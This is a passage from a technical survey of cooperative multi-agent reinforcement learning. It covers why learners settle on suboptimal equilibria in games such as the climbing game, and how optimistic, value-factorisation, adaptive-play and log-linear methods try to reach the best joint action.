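Slow cooling probably helps because it gives the players time to drop one pair of outer actions. If they happen to use a2 and b2 a little less, a0 and b0 incur the penalty less often, so the players choose them more, which makes a2 and b2 worse still. Once player 2 has stopped using b2, a0 has a higher expected payoff than a1 as long as player 2 chooses b0 more than a sixth of the time.

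This route is harder to find in the climbing game, where a0 and b0 are penalized when the other agent plays its middle action, and a1 looks slightly better than a0 from the start. Even with the best schedule Matignon and colleagues found, independent Q-learners reached the payoff of 11 in only 16% of trials.

### From one state to many

With several states, a Q-learner adds the estimated value of the next state $s'$ to the reward:

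$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\max_u Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)\Big].$$

Wei and Luke point out that coordination failures can then spread through these later values. In the entry game, suppose a partner still chooses A only half the time at state 2. The learner's best action there is A, which earns 5 on average, so entering together seems worth 4.5, less than the 6 for staying out. Entry becomes attractive only when the partner chooses A more than two thirds of the time. But players who stay out rarely visit state 2, so they have few chances to learn that their partner has improved.

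Matignon and colleagues tested independent Q-learners on a game much like Opt In or Out, with a payoff of 7 for staying out. The learners found the best joint policy in all 200 trials when there was no penalty for a mismatch inside, but in only 6% of trials when the penalty was 100. In the other 94%, they learned to stay out.

### What policy gradient guarantees

Many modern systems adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating values and choosing the best action. In *independent policy gradient*, each player shifts its probabilities slightly in the direction that would most increase its own expected reward if its partners kept theirs fixed.

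*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that policy gradient converges in Markov potential games, which have a potential function defined on joint policies instead of joint actions. In a team Markov game, the potential is the common value.

The proof combines the players' separate steps into one step uphill on the shared function. Repeated uphill steps on a smooth function lead close to a *stationary point*, where no small step within the allowed probabilities brings a noticeable gain. With the partners' policies fixed, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where a stationary point is optimal. A joint stationary point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

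But the last step of the proof applies only to one player at a time. A joint policy can be stationary and still be far from the best, because equilibria can have different values. In Aumann and Sorin's table, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the players choose A. The common payoff is $3xy - x - y + 1$, so player 1 moves towards A when $y$ is above 1/3 and towards B when it is below. With small steps, the players end up at (B, B), worth 1, whenever $x+y$ starts below 2/3, which is true of 22% of starting points. In the climbing game, players who start with equal probabilities and take small steps end up at the outcome worth 7.

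The theorem also bounds how long convergence takes. In an *ε-approximate* Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Leonardos and colleagues show that players with exact gradients need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach one, and players who estimate gradients from experience need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$. According to *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), later work reduced the second figure to $1/\varepsilon^{4.5}$. With that rate, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of steps by about 23 instead of 64. This improvement makes learning faster but does not lead players to a better equilibrium.

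Recent theory for very large teams gives the same kind of guarantee. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a coordinator who can observe only $k$ of many identical agents at each step. The coordinator and the agents take turns improving their policies, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Anand and Karmarkar describe the result as a local optimum, so alternating improvements can still stop at a bad equilibrium even if the coordinator observes more agents.

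### Values that must rise together

Another family of methods trains the players together and lets them act separately. *Value factorisation* gives each player $i$ its own value function $Q_i$ and combines these into an estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the joint value. VDN, an early method, adds them up. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one player's value never lowers the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every player } i.$$

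This restriction means that players who each choose their own highest-valued action also maximise $Q_{tot}$, so they don't have to search through all the joint actions. The drawback is that each player must rank its actions the same way whatever the others do. That is impossible in this table:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **a1** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **a2** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

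Player 1 should rank a0 first against b0 and last against b1 or b2. If $Q_1$ ranks a0 first, $Q_{tot}$ can't value (a0, b1) below (a1, b1), and if $Q_1$ ranks a0 last, $Q_{tot}$ can't value (a0, b0) above (a1, b0).

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes the resulting dilemma. To raise the estimate for the best cell above −12, QMIX must overestimate the cells worth −12 or underestimate those worth 0 by more than 12. The paper concludes that these errors outweigh the benefit of getting the best cell right. For this table, however, that depends on how often each cell appears in the training data. If all nine cells count equally, these are the best fits with a0 and b0 ranked last or first:

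| True value | Estimate with a0 and b0 last | Estimate with a0 and b0 first |
|---|---|---|
| **8** (one cell) | −8 | 8 |
| **−12** (four cells) | −8 | −6 |
| **0** (four cells) | 0 | −6 |
| **Total squared error** | 320 | 288 |

The fit that favors the optimum is slightly better. But if each player chooses its first action less than about 31.5% of the time, the other fit has the smaller error. Learners are likely to start choosing that action less often, because a0 averages −5.3 against a random partner and the other actions average −4. They then rarely see the best cell, so its estimate has little effect on the total error and falls towards −12. The sum used by VDN is even more restrictive. With equal weights, its best fit estimates the best cell at −6.2 and the cells worth 0 at −3.6, so the players choose a cell worth 0. *QTRAN* (2019) had already used a symmetric three-by-three game to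 illustrate this weakness.

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on the same table with 12 in place of 8, using mostly greedy choices. QMIX estimated the best cell at −12.0 and chose an outcome worth 0. In a second table, it chose an outcome worth 10 when 12 was available. When they removed the restriction on how values combine, the learner found the outcome worth 12 in both games.

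They also offer a proof that learning moves away from solutions that fit every payoff but lead players to choose the wrong action. The proof can't be correct as stated, because it treats these solutions as saddle points of the squared error. Squared error can't be negative, so a solution with zero error is a minimum. The evidence for dropping the restriction is therefore experimental.

### Do current methods still get stuck?

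Older comparisons of neural-network methods showed a similar pattern to the tabular experiments. In 2022, Christianos and colleagues reported that two widely used policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and MAA2C, reached an optimum in the penalty game but not in the two- or three-player climbing game.

Researchers still report such failures. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) found that QMIX missed the best joint action in a three-by-three game, but that QPLEX, a more flexible method, did not. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game as a test because many algorithms still get stuck at its safer outcomes.

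In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why more flexible factorisation has not solved the problem. In many of these methods, the players' current choice affects how the training procedure weights or fits the payoffs, and the new fit determines their next choice. A joint action is a *stable point* if choosing it produces a fit that leads the players to choose it again. They show that QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points, and that in Weighted QMIX the optimum is sometimes not stable. In ResQ, the optimum is the only stable point, but other fits are equally good there, so the players can find the optimum and then lose it.

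Tao and colleagues tested these methods on a hunting task with eight agents, where at least two must cooperate to capture the prey and an agent that tries alone incurs a penalty. With no penalty, every method did well. As the penalty rose to 5, the existing methods learned not to attempt a capture, and their returns fell to about 0. Their own method, MRVF, still performed well. It searches in rounds and treats every joint action no better than the previous choice as worth zero, so that only improvements stand out.

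MRVF also found the optimum in randomly generated games with three agents and five actions each. It usually found the optimum with five agents, but with eight actions each, rewarding combinations became too rare to find reliably.

These failures can go unnoticed on popular benchmarks. QMIX does well in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where teams of units fight battles. Tao and colleagues explain that a single agent's action at one step has little effect on the overall result in this benchmark, so an agent is rarely penalized for acting without its partners.

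## Does optimism about partners lead learners to better equilibria?

Ordinary learners give up on a0 in the climbing game because it earns little on average while their partners are still trying things out. But those low rewards come from the partner's exploration, which will end. An optimistic learner therefore values an action by what it yields when the partners play their part:

$$g_i(a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

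Player 1's three actions are then worth 11, 7 and 5, and player 2's are worth 11, 7 and 6, so both players rank the right action first. This works in any one-shot team game with a single best joint action, because the highest value of $g_i$ is then the highest payoff in the table, and a player can reach it only by playing their part of that joint action. Claus and Boutilier had already proposed optimistic exploration in their 1998 paper.

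Six rounds of the climbing game are enough to separate the two kinds of learner. The last two columns give player 1's estimate for the action just played, first as the average of its rewards so far and then as the highest of them:

| Round | Joint action | Reward | Average so far | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a0, b1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| **2** | a2, b2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **3** | a0, b0 | 11 | −9.5 | 11 |
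| **4** | a1, b1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **5** | a1, b0 | −30 | −11.5 | 7 |
| **6** | a2, b0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

An averaging player 1 now prefers a2, which it estimates at 2.5, while an optimistic player 1 prefers a0, which it estimates at 11. From the same rounds, an averaging player 2 prefers b2 and an optimistic one prefers b0. If both players then act on their estimates, they get 5 if both average and 11 if both are optimistic.

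### Three update rules

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into *distributed Q-learning*. Each player starts with the lowest possible estimates and only ever raises them:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\Big\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u)\Big\}.$$

The players don't need to see each other's actions. To handle ties, a second rule lets a player change policy only when the current action no longer has the highest estimate. When the players first try a0 and b0 together in the penalty game, both actions reach an estimate of 10 in the same round, so both players adopt them at once. If they later discover that (a2, b2) also yields 10, neither switches.

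Matignon and colleagues report that this method provably finds an optimal joint policy in team Markov games without randomness. In the entry game, two joint entries are enough to find it if both players choose A during the first. That choice sets the estimate for A at state 2 to 10, and the next joint entry sets the estimate for entering to 9.

The players still have to come across the best outcome once. Suppose each has three actions, has settled on the wrong one, and picks among all three at random 10% of the time. Each then plays the right one in one round out of 30. Two players find the best joint action after 900 rounds on average, and five players after about 24 million.

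*Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lowers estimates too, but slowly. Write $\delta$ for the new evidence, $r + \gamma\max_u Q_i(s',u)$. The rule uses two learning rates, with $\alpha > \beta$:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge Q_i(s,a_i),\\ (1-\beta)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

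If $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, this is ordinary Q-learning, and if $\beta$ is 0, estimates never fall. How small $\beta$ has to be depends on the payoffs. Against a partner who acts at random, an estimate settles where its upward and downward pulls balance. For a0 in the climbing game, with $\rho = \beta/\alpha$ and small learning rates, that point is

$$11 - Q = \rho\,\big[(Q + 30) + Q\big], \quad\text{so}\quad Q = \frac{11-30\rho}{1+2\rho}.$$

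The same calculation for the other actions shows that player 1 ranks a0 first when $\beta$ is less than a fifth of $\alpha$, and player 2 ranks b0 first when $\beta$ is less than a seventh of $\alpha$. A larger penalty would require a smaller $\beta$.

*Lenient learning* makes players less optimistic over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that players should ignore most low rewards early on, when their partners mostly choose poor actions, and ignore fewer as their partners' behavior stabilizes. Each action has a temperature that falls slightly each time the player takes that action. A reward above the action's current estimate always updates the estimate, while a lower reward does so with a probability that rises as the temperature falls.

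### When luck looks like coordination

An optimist assumes that a low reward was caused by the partner and that a high one is repeatable. Both assumptions can be wrong if the rewards are random. In a variant of the climbing game by Kapetanakis and Kudenko, (a1, b1) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but if the fourth round above had given 14, both optimists would have moved to (a1, b1). Under distributed Q-learning, the estimate of 14 would never fall, no matter how many zeros followed.

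A random safe option can have the same effect. In Matignon and colleagues' version of Opt In or Out, a penalty of 100 drove most ordinary learners to stay out, but distributed and hysteretic learners found the better policy every time. The researchers then replaced the certain reward of 7 for staying out with an even chance of 14 or 0, while coordinating inside still earned a reward of 10. Distributed learners stayed out in every trial, even without a penalty, because they valued staying out at 14. Ordinary learners coordinated inside in every trial when there was no penalty. With the penalty of 100, hysteretic learners did so in 39% of trials.

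Random transitions also mislead optimistic learners. In one of Wei and Luke's games, the best joint action leads to a rewarding state half the time, and worse ones do so 40% or 30% of the time. Distributed Q-learning gives all of them the same value because each has led there at least once. It found the best policy in 23% of runs, and ordinary Q-learning found it in 53%.

### Optimism that responds to evidence

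Panait and colleagues show how fading leniency can correct such a mistake. In their example, every reward in the climbing game is random but keeps its original average. Both learners first value their middle actions at close to 14. As they keep choosing those actions, the temperatures fall, the learners begin to count the zero rewards, and their estimates drop towards 7. They then try other actions. Because they have used a0 and b0 much less, they are still lenient towards those two and ignore the penalties long enough to discover that they work well together. This happened in 93.5% of runs.

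Wei and Luke developed the method into LMRL2, which also handles games with many states. It takes a low reward into account with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta\,T(s,a))},$$

where the temperature $T$ starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% with each use, and $\theta$ sets how long leniency lasts. With $\theta = 1$ in a one-state game, a low reward counts 2% of the time at first, about 39% after 640 uses and 90% after 950.

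With several states, players may stop being lenient at early states before they have learned what to do in later ones. In the entry game, they visit state 1 every time but state 2 only when both enter. LMRL2 therefore mixes some of the next state's temperature into the current state's, which keeps the players lenient about entering while state 2 is still unfamiliar.

*Frequency-based* methods ask how often an action has produced its best reward. The original, FMQ, adds a bonus for actions that often do so. Matignon and colleagues' later versions move between the average estimate $Q$ and the optimistic estimate $Q_{\max}$ according to that frequency, $F$:

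$$E(a) = \big(1-F(a)\big)\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a).$$

If the partner always plays b1 and (a1, b1) yields 14 half the time, a1 gets $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 14 = 10.5$. When the partner plays b0, a0 always yields 11, so it gets 11 and stays ahead by only 0.5. If (a1, b1) instead yielded 28 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, its average would still be 7, but a1 would get 12.25 and overtake a0.

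Wei and Luke compared these methods on three versions of the climbing game. These are the numbers of runs, out of 10,000, that ended at the best joint action:

| Method | Fixed rewards | (a1, b1) random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Q-learning** | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| **Distributed** | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| **Hysteretic** | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| **FMQ** | 9,956 | 9,857 | 3,894 |
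| **SOoN (later frequency-based method)** | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 |
| **Lenient (LMRL2)** | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

All the optimistic methods solve the original game, and the ones that adjust their optimism handle randomness best. But Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game. The best $\theta$ for LMRL2 was 10 million with fixed rewards, 1,000 in the second version and 10 in the third. A value of 10 million keeps the method optimistic more or less permanently. Anyone using the method on a new problem would have to find a suitable value. LMRL2 also does not come with a proof that it reaches the optimum, and Panait and colleagues had left formal guarantees for future work.

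The success of an optimistic learner also depends on its partner being optimistic. When Wei and Luke paired LMRL2 with a distributed learner in the original climbing game, the pair found the optimum in 9,933 of 10,000 runs. When the partner was an ordinary Q-learner, the pair found the optimum in only 27 runs. The partners used default settings, so tuning might have helped, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. An averaging partner abandons b0 early, and without b0 the optimistic learner's estimate of a0 is too high.

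### Pareto Actor-Critic

A learner that sees only its own rewards can't tell whether a reward of 0 came from bad luck or from its partner's choice. If it can also see joint actions during training, it can average out the randomness in rewards and still be optimistic about its partner. Christianos and colleagues use this approach in Pareto Actor-Critic, or Pareto-AC. An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, using a value estimate, the critic. Pareto-AC's critic estimates $Q(s,a)$ for joint actions during training, while each actor uses only its own observations and can later act alone.

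The method assumes that partners will choose whatever is best for player $i$, given player $i$'s own action:

$$a_{-i}^{+} = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

In a team game, and in any game they call no-conflict, the outcome that is best for one player is best for all, so partners have every reason to help bring it about. Each actor then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\,\big(Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}^{+}) - V(s)\big)\Big],$$

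where $o_i$ is what the player has observed so far and $V(s)$ is a baseline. An action becomes more likely if its value is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. An ordinary actor-critic would use the partners' actual actions in place of $a_{-i}^{+}$.

Suppose player 1 in the climbing game starts with equal probabilities and uses the average value of the three actions as the baseline. These are the differences from it:

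| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner acts at random** | −2.9 | −2.2 | +5.1 |
| **Partner assumed to help** | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.7 |

A player who follows the first row would move towards a2, and one who follows the second would move towards a0. If player 2 began to favor b2, the second row would stay the same, but in the first row a0 would gain nothing from its one good cell.

Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto-AC with seven other algorithms, running each five times. Only Pareto-AC reached an optimum in the penalty game as well as in the two-player and three-player climbing games. The most similar algorithm, Friends-QL, makes the same assumption about partners but uses Q-learning. It solved both climbing games, but in the penalty game its players sometimes aimed for different optima and received −100.

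The success in the penalty game is hard to explain from the loss alone. With an exact critic, a0 and a2 are both worth 10 whatever the partner does, so the loss doesn't push the players towards the same one. Christianos and colleagues credit the policy network, but they don't prove that it will break such ties.

They also tested the stag hunt and the other two-by-two no-conflict games with differing payoffs. Pareto-AC and Friends-QL found the best equilibrium in all 21. Independent Q-learning and the policy-gradient method MAA2C did not do so consistently in three, all of which resemble the stag hunt. In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) found that the established algorithms they tested still tended towards the safe outcome in a repeated stag hunt. Their remedy uses regret and a measure of group welfare instead of optimism.

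In larger tasks, Pareto-AC kept attempting joint actions despite earlier penalties for failed attempts. In one task, two agents push a boulder across a grid, with a reward of 0.1 for each joint push and a penalty of 0.1 when one agent tries to push alone. Pareto-AC's returns were negative for the first half of training but ended up higher than any other algorithm's. In a foraging task, two agents receive 1 for collecting food together and −0.6 for a failed attempt. Only Pareto-AC and a variant of it earned much more than 0, because the other algorithms learned not to try. With three agents, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO reached about 0.6.

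Limited optimism worked better than full optimism, however. When the critic's targets included only one actual reward before assuming ideal partners, the critic overestimated returns in the foraging task and the agents did worse. The agents did better when the targets first added up several actual rewards, which reflect what the partners really did.

Christianos and colleagues guarantee only that, with a table of action probabilities and small enough steps, an exact update never lowers the value the players would achieve if their partners behaved as assumed. The guarantee does not cover the value they actually achieve, nor does it prove that they reach the best equilibrium.

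### The cost of considering every partner action

The maximum over $a_{-i}$ takes much more computation as teams grow. With ten agents and four actions each, a player's nine partners have $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible combinations of actions. Pareto-AC evaluates these in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce their number.

The variant, PACDCG, approximates the joint value by a sum over single agents and pairs of agents:

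$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{i<j} Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j).$$

An algorithm that passes messages between the agents in a graph can then search for a good joint action without listing every one. PACDCG solved the two-player climbing game but reached a suboptimal outcome in the three-player version. Christianos and colleagues think this is because a sum over pairs of agents can't represent a reward that requires three agents to act together.

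They tested PACDCG with seven and nine agents on two StarCraft tasks, but those tasks don't penalize failed attempts at coordination, so other algorithms also solved them. They say exploration is another obstacle for large teams in risky tasks. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions in every state, and the critic can't guide agents toward a joint action if it has had no chance to learn that action's value.

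### Optimism as a taste for risk

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* connects these rules to the theory of decisions under risk. A risk-neutral player values a gamble at its average. A *risk-seeking* player gives extra weight to good results, for instance through the *entropic* value

$$V^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\, e^{\beta Q^\pi(s,a)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures the taste for risk and has nothing to do with the learning rate above. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the formula gives the average, and as it grows, it approaches the highest value that has any chance of occurring. Applied to player 1's actions in the climbing game, with a partner who acts at random, it gives:

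| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$\beta$ near 0** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| **$\beta = 0.2$** | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| **$\beta$ very large** | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Both players rank their part of the optimum first once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13.

A second way of writing the same value explains why this counts as optimism:

$$V^\pi(s) = \max_{\hat\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\, Q^\pi(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)\Big].$$

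The player imagines that the team follows a better joint policy, $\hat\pi$, but incurs a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between $\hat\pi$ and the actual policy, $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ reduces this penalty and so allows more optimism. The paper derives a policy gradient for this value. The gradient gives exponentially more weight to joint actions that do better than expected.

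Its first experiment uses the gridworld where risk-neutral learning concentrated on (4, 4), even with exact values. With the optimistic update, also with exact values, the two agents spent most of their time at (2, 2), which is better but riskier.

In the second experiment, two agents learned from samples to balance a ball on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1, with standard deviations of 1.6, 2.0 and 4.1. The optimistic setting's lead over hysteretic Q-learning is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

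In the exact version, optimism applies to the players' actions and not to chance events, because $Q^\pi$ already averages over the next state. The version that learns from samples does not separate the two, and the paper derives it only for deterministic transitions. If rewards are random, taking the exponential of each one makes the learner optimistic about chance as well. At $\beta = 0.25$, an even chance of 14 or 0 has an entropic value of about 11.3, which is higher than that of a guaranteed 11.

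The paper also proves that, if play can start in any state, a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of its policy gradient exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, whether or not it is optimal. Once the partner is certain to play b1, assigning any probability to b0 incurs an infinite penalty, so the entropic value of a0 is −30 for every $\beta$. Risk-seeking can therefore steer players towards the payoff of 11 while they are still randomising, but it gives them no reason to leave the payoff of 7 if they have already settled there.

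## Which learning rules are guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium?

Most of the optimistic rules have not been proven to find the optimum, and the proof for distributed Q-learning covers only games without randomness. Two other approaches have guarantees that also cover games with randomness. In the first, players learn the payoffs and then act on a simplified game in which they can't get stuck at the bad equilibria. In the second, players keep making mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, so in the long run they spend most of their time at the best outcome.

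### A game of zeros and ones

Wang and Sandholm proved that their method, *optimal adaptive learning*, converges with probability 1 to an optimal equilibrium in any team Markov game with finitely many states and actions. When the players already know $Q^*$, they replace the game at each state with a *virtual game*, in which joint actions that maximise $Q^*$ have a payoff of 1 and all others have a payoff of 0.

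In their three-player game, the three full matches then pay 1 and the other 24 joint actions pay 0. The six equilibria that were worth 5 are still equilibria, because a player who deviates alone still gets 0, but they are no longer strict. If the players have chosen actions 1, 2 and 3, player 2 is now indifferent and may switch to 1. Player 3 can then earn 1 by switching to 1 too. In the original game, player 2's switch would have lowered the payoff from 5 to −20.

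A path like this always exists. If one player can reach an optimal joint action by changing alone, that change is a best response. If nobody can, all of each player's actions tie as best responses, so the players can switch one at a time to their parts of an optimal joint action. With $n$ players this takes at most $n$ steps. The team can still incur real penalties along the way. In the climbing game, a player who leaves (a1, b1) for a0 loses nothing in the virtual game, but the team receives −30 in that round.

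### Adaptive play and the trouble with ties

The players also need a way to follow such a path when they all move at once. Wang and Sandholm started from *adaptive play*, which Peyton Young proposed in 1993. Each player remembers the last $m$ joint actions. In each round, each player draws $k$ of them at random, uses them to estimate how often the others choose each action, and plays a best response, breaking ties at random. Because the players draw different samples, sometimes only one of them changes action.

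Young proved that adaptive play settles on a strict equilibrium if every joint action can lead to one through a series of single-player best responses and the samples are small enough relative to the memory. In the virtual game above, the only strict equilibria are the three full matches, so adaptive play settles on one of them.

But some virtual games have no strict equilibrium. Suppose two guards earn 1 unless both leave their post:

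| | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave** | 1 | 0 |

Three cells are optimal, and in each of them at least one guard could switch without loss. If both guards have stayed for a long time, each expects the other to stay, so each is indifferent and tosses a coin. Both then leave a quarter of the time. Adaptive play never settles in this game, because the guards toss coins again whenever they have seen each other stay for long enough.

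Wang and Sandholm therefore added a rule and called the result *biased adaptive play*. If the other players' actions did not change across the sampled rounds and form part of an optimal joint action, and at least one sampled round was optimal, the player repeats their own action from the most recent optimal round in the sample. Otherwise the player follows ordinary adaptive play. Under this rule, two guards who have both been staying will keep staying.

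The proof requires $m \ge k(n+2)$. Three players who each sample four rounds, for example, must remember at least 20.

### Learning the payoffs at the same time

Players who don't know the game estimate its rewards and transition probabilities from experience, then calculate $Q$ from those estimates. Random errors can make equally good joint actions look different. For example, two joint actions worth 10 each might have estimates of 10.02 and 9.97, and a player who received different noisy rewards might rank them the other way round. Each player therefore treats a joint action as optimal if its estimate is within some tolerance of the highest.

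The tolerance has to shrink to zero, or a joint action slightly worse than the best could count as optimal forever. If it shrinks too quickly, though, estimation errors can keep excluding joint actions that really are optimal. Let $N$ be the number of times the players have tried the combination of state and joint action that they have tried least. Wang and Sandholm show that the error in $Q$ is eventually at most a constant times

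$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\log N}{N}},$$

so the tolerance must fall more slowly than this. A tolerance of $N^{-1/4}$ would do. At $N = 10{,}000$ it is 0.1, while the expression above is about 0.015. Eventually the tolerance is much larger than the error but smaller than the gap between the best payoff and the next best, and from then on the virtual game is correct.

The players must keep trying every joint action in every state, but less and less often. Once the virtual game is correct, this exploration disturbs biased adaptive play less and less, and the players converge without ever finding out when the game became correct.

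Because the players estimate $Q^*$, habitually playing (B, B) at state 2 of the entry game doesn't make entry look bad once they have learned the payoff for (A, A).

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Ten players with five actions each would have to try nearly ten million joint actions in every state just to bring $N$ to 1. Each player must also observe what all the others did.

The guarantee also requires the players to visit every state repeatedly, which is generally impossible when there are infinitely many states. In *Emerging coordination in infinite team Markov games*, Melo and Ribeiro (2008) let players draw their samples from the visited states most similar to the current one. They prove that if $Q^*$ changes smoothly from state to state, the players coordinate in all but a negligible part of the state space. The proof assumes that the players already know $Q^*$.

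### Which mistakes are easy to make?

The second approach comes from economics. In 1993 Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, studied players who usually choose best responses but occasionally make mistakes. These mistakes can move players from any joint action to any other, so they never stay at one equilibrium forever. In the long run, the share of rounds they spend at each joint action settles to a fixed value. A joint action is *stochastically stable* if its share doesn't shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer.

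*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to find the stochastically stable joint actions. A move has *resistance* $R$ if its probability shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^R$ as the mistake rate $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A best response has resistance 0, and the resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its moves. For each joint action, the method finds the set of moves with the lowest total resistance that leads there from every other joint action. The joint actions with the smallest such total are stochastically stable. When players can settle at only two equilibria, the stable one is the one whose lowest-resistance path to the other has the higher resistance.

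The result depends on which mistakes players make. Suppose that in the climbing game one randomly chosen player revises each round, choosing a best response with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action otherwise. A single mistake can then move the pair from either equilibrium to the other. If player 1 mistakenly switches from a1 to a0, player 2's best response is b0, and the pair reaches 11. The opposite mistake can return the pair to 7, because b1 is the best response to a1. Both equilibria are therefore stochastically stable. Four mistakes can lead away from 11 and only two away from 7, so as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the pair spends one third of its time at 11 and two thirds at 7.

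### Log-linear learning

*Log-linear learning*, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, makes a mistake less likely the more it costs. One randomly chosen player revises each round while the others repeat their actions. If the others are playing $a_{-i}$, player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a_i,a_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u(b,a_{-i})/\tau}},$$

where $u$ is the common payoff and $\tau$ is the temperature. This looks like the Boltzmann exploration that Claus and Boutilier used, but the player compares payoffs against the partners' current actions, whereas their learners compared averages over past play.

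In a common-payoff game, the long-run probability of each joint action is

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{u(a')/\tau}}.$$

To see why, take two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ that differ only in player $i$'s action. The probability of moving from $a$ to $a'$ is $\frac{1}{n}e^{u(a')/\tau}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator of player $i$'s choice rule. That sum depends only on the others' actions, so it is the same for the move back. Hence

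$$\mu(a)\,P(a\to a') \;\propto\; \frac{e^{u(a)/\tau}\,e^{u(a')/\tau}}{nZ} \;\propto\; \mu(a')\,P(a'\to a).$$

The players move from $a$ to $a'$ as often as from $a'$ to $a$, so the distribution doesn't change. The same argument works for any potential game, with the potential in place of $u$.

As the temperature falls, the highest payoff takes over. The penalties of −30 don't affect this, and neither does the order in which the players tried things. But the time needed grows very quickly, as exact calculations for the climbing game show:

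| Temperature | Long-run share of rounds at 11 | Average rounds to get from 7 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 78% | 150 |
| **1** | 97% | 3,300 |
| **0.5** | 99.96% | 2.8 million |

The resistance of a move is now the best payoff available to the player minus the payoff from the action they chose. The easiest way out of (a1, b1) starts with player 2 switching to b2, which lowers the payoff from 7 to 6. Player 1 then switches to a0, which lowers it to 0, and player 2's best response is b0. The resistances are 1, 6 and 0, for a total of 7, so the waiting time grows roughly like $e^{7/\tau}$. Leaving the optimum has a resistance of at least 11.

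The players' third actions, a2 and b2, lead ordinary learners away from the optimum, but they help here. Without them, the only path from 7 to 11 would go through −30, with a resistance of 37. At temperature 1, the average wait would be more than $10^{16}$ rounds.

### How long convergence takes

This trade-off between accuracy and speed is general. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove that in potential games the time to approach the long-run distribution is at most exponential in $1/\tau$ and in the largest difference in potential, and that some games do take exponentially long. When every player has a dominant strategy, this time has an upper bound that does not depend on $\tau$.

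Larger teams also need a lower temperature. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) uses the fact that the long-run average payoff at temperature $\tau$ is within $\tau\log|A|$ of the best, where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. In the climbing game at temperature 1, this bound is 2.2, while the actual shortfall is 0.12. For ten players with five actions each, the bound is about $16\tau$.

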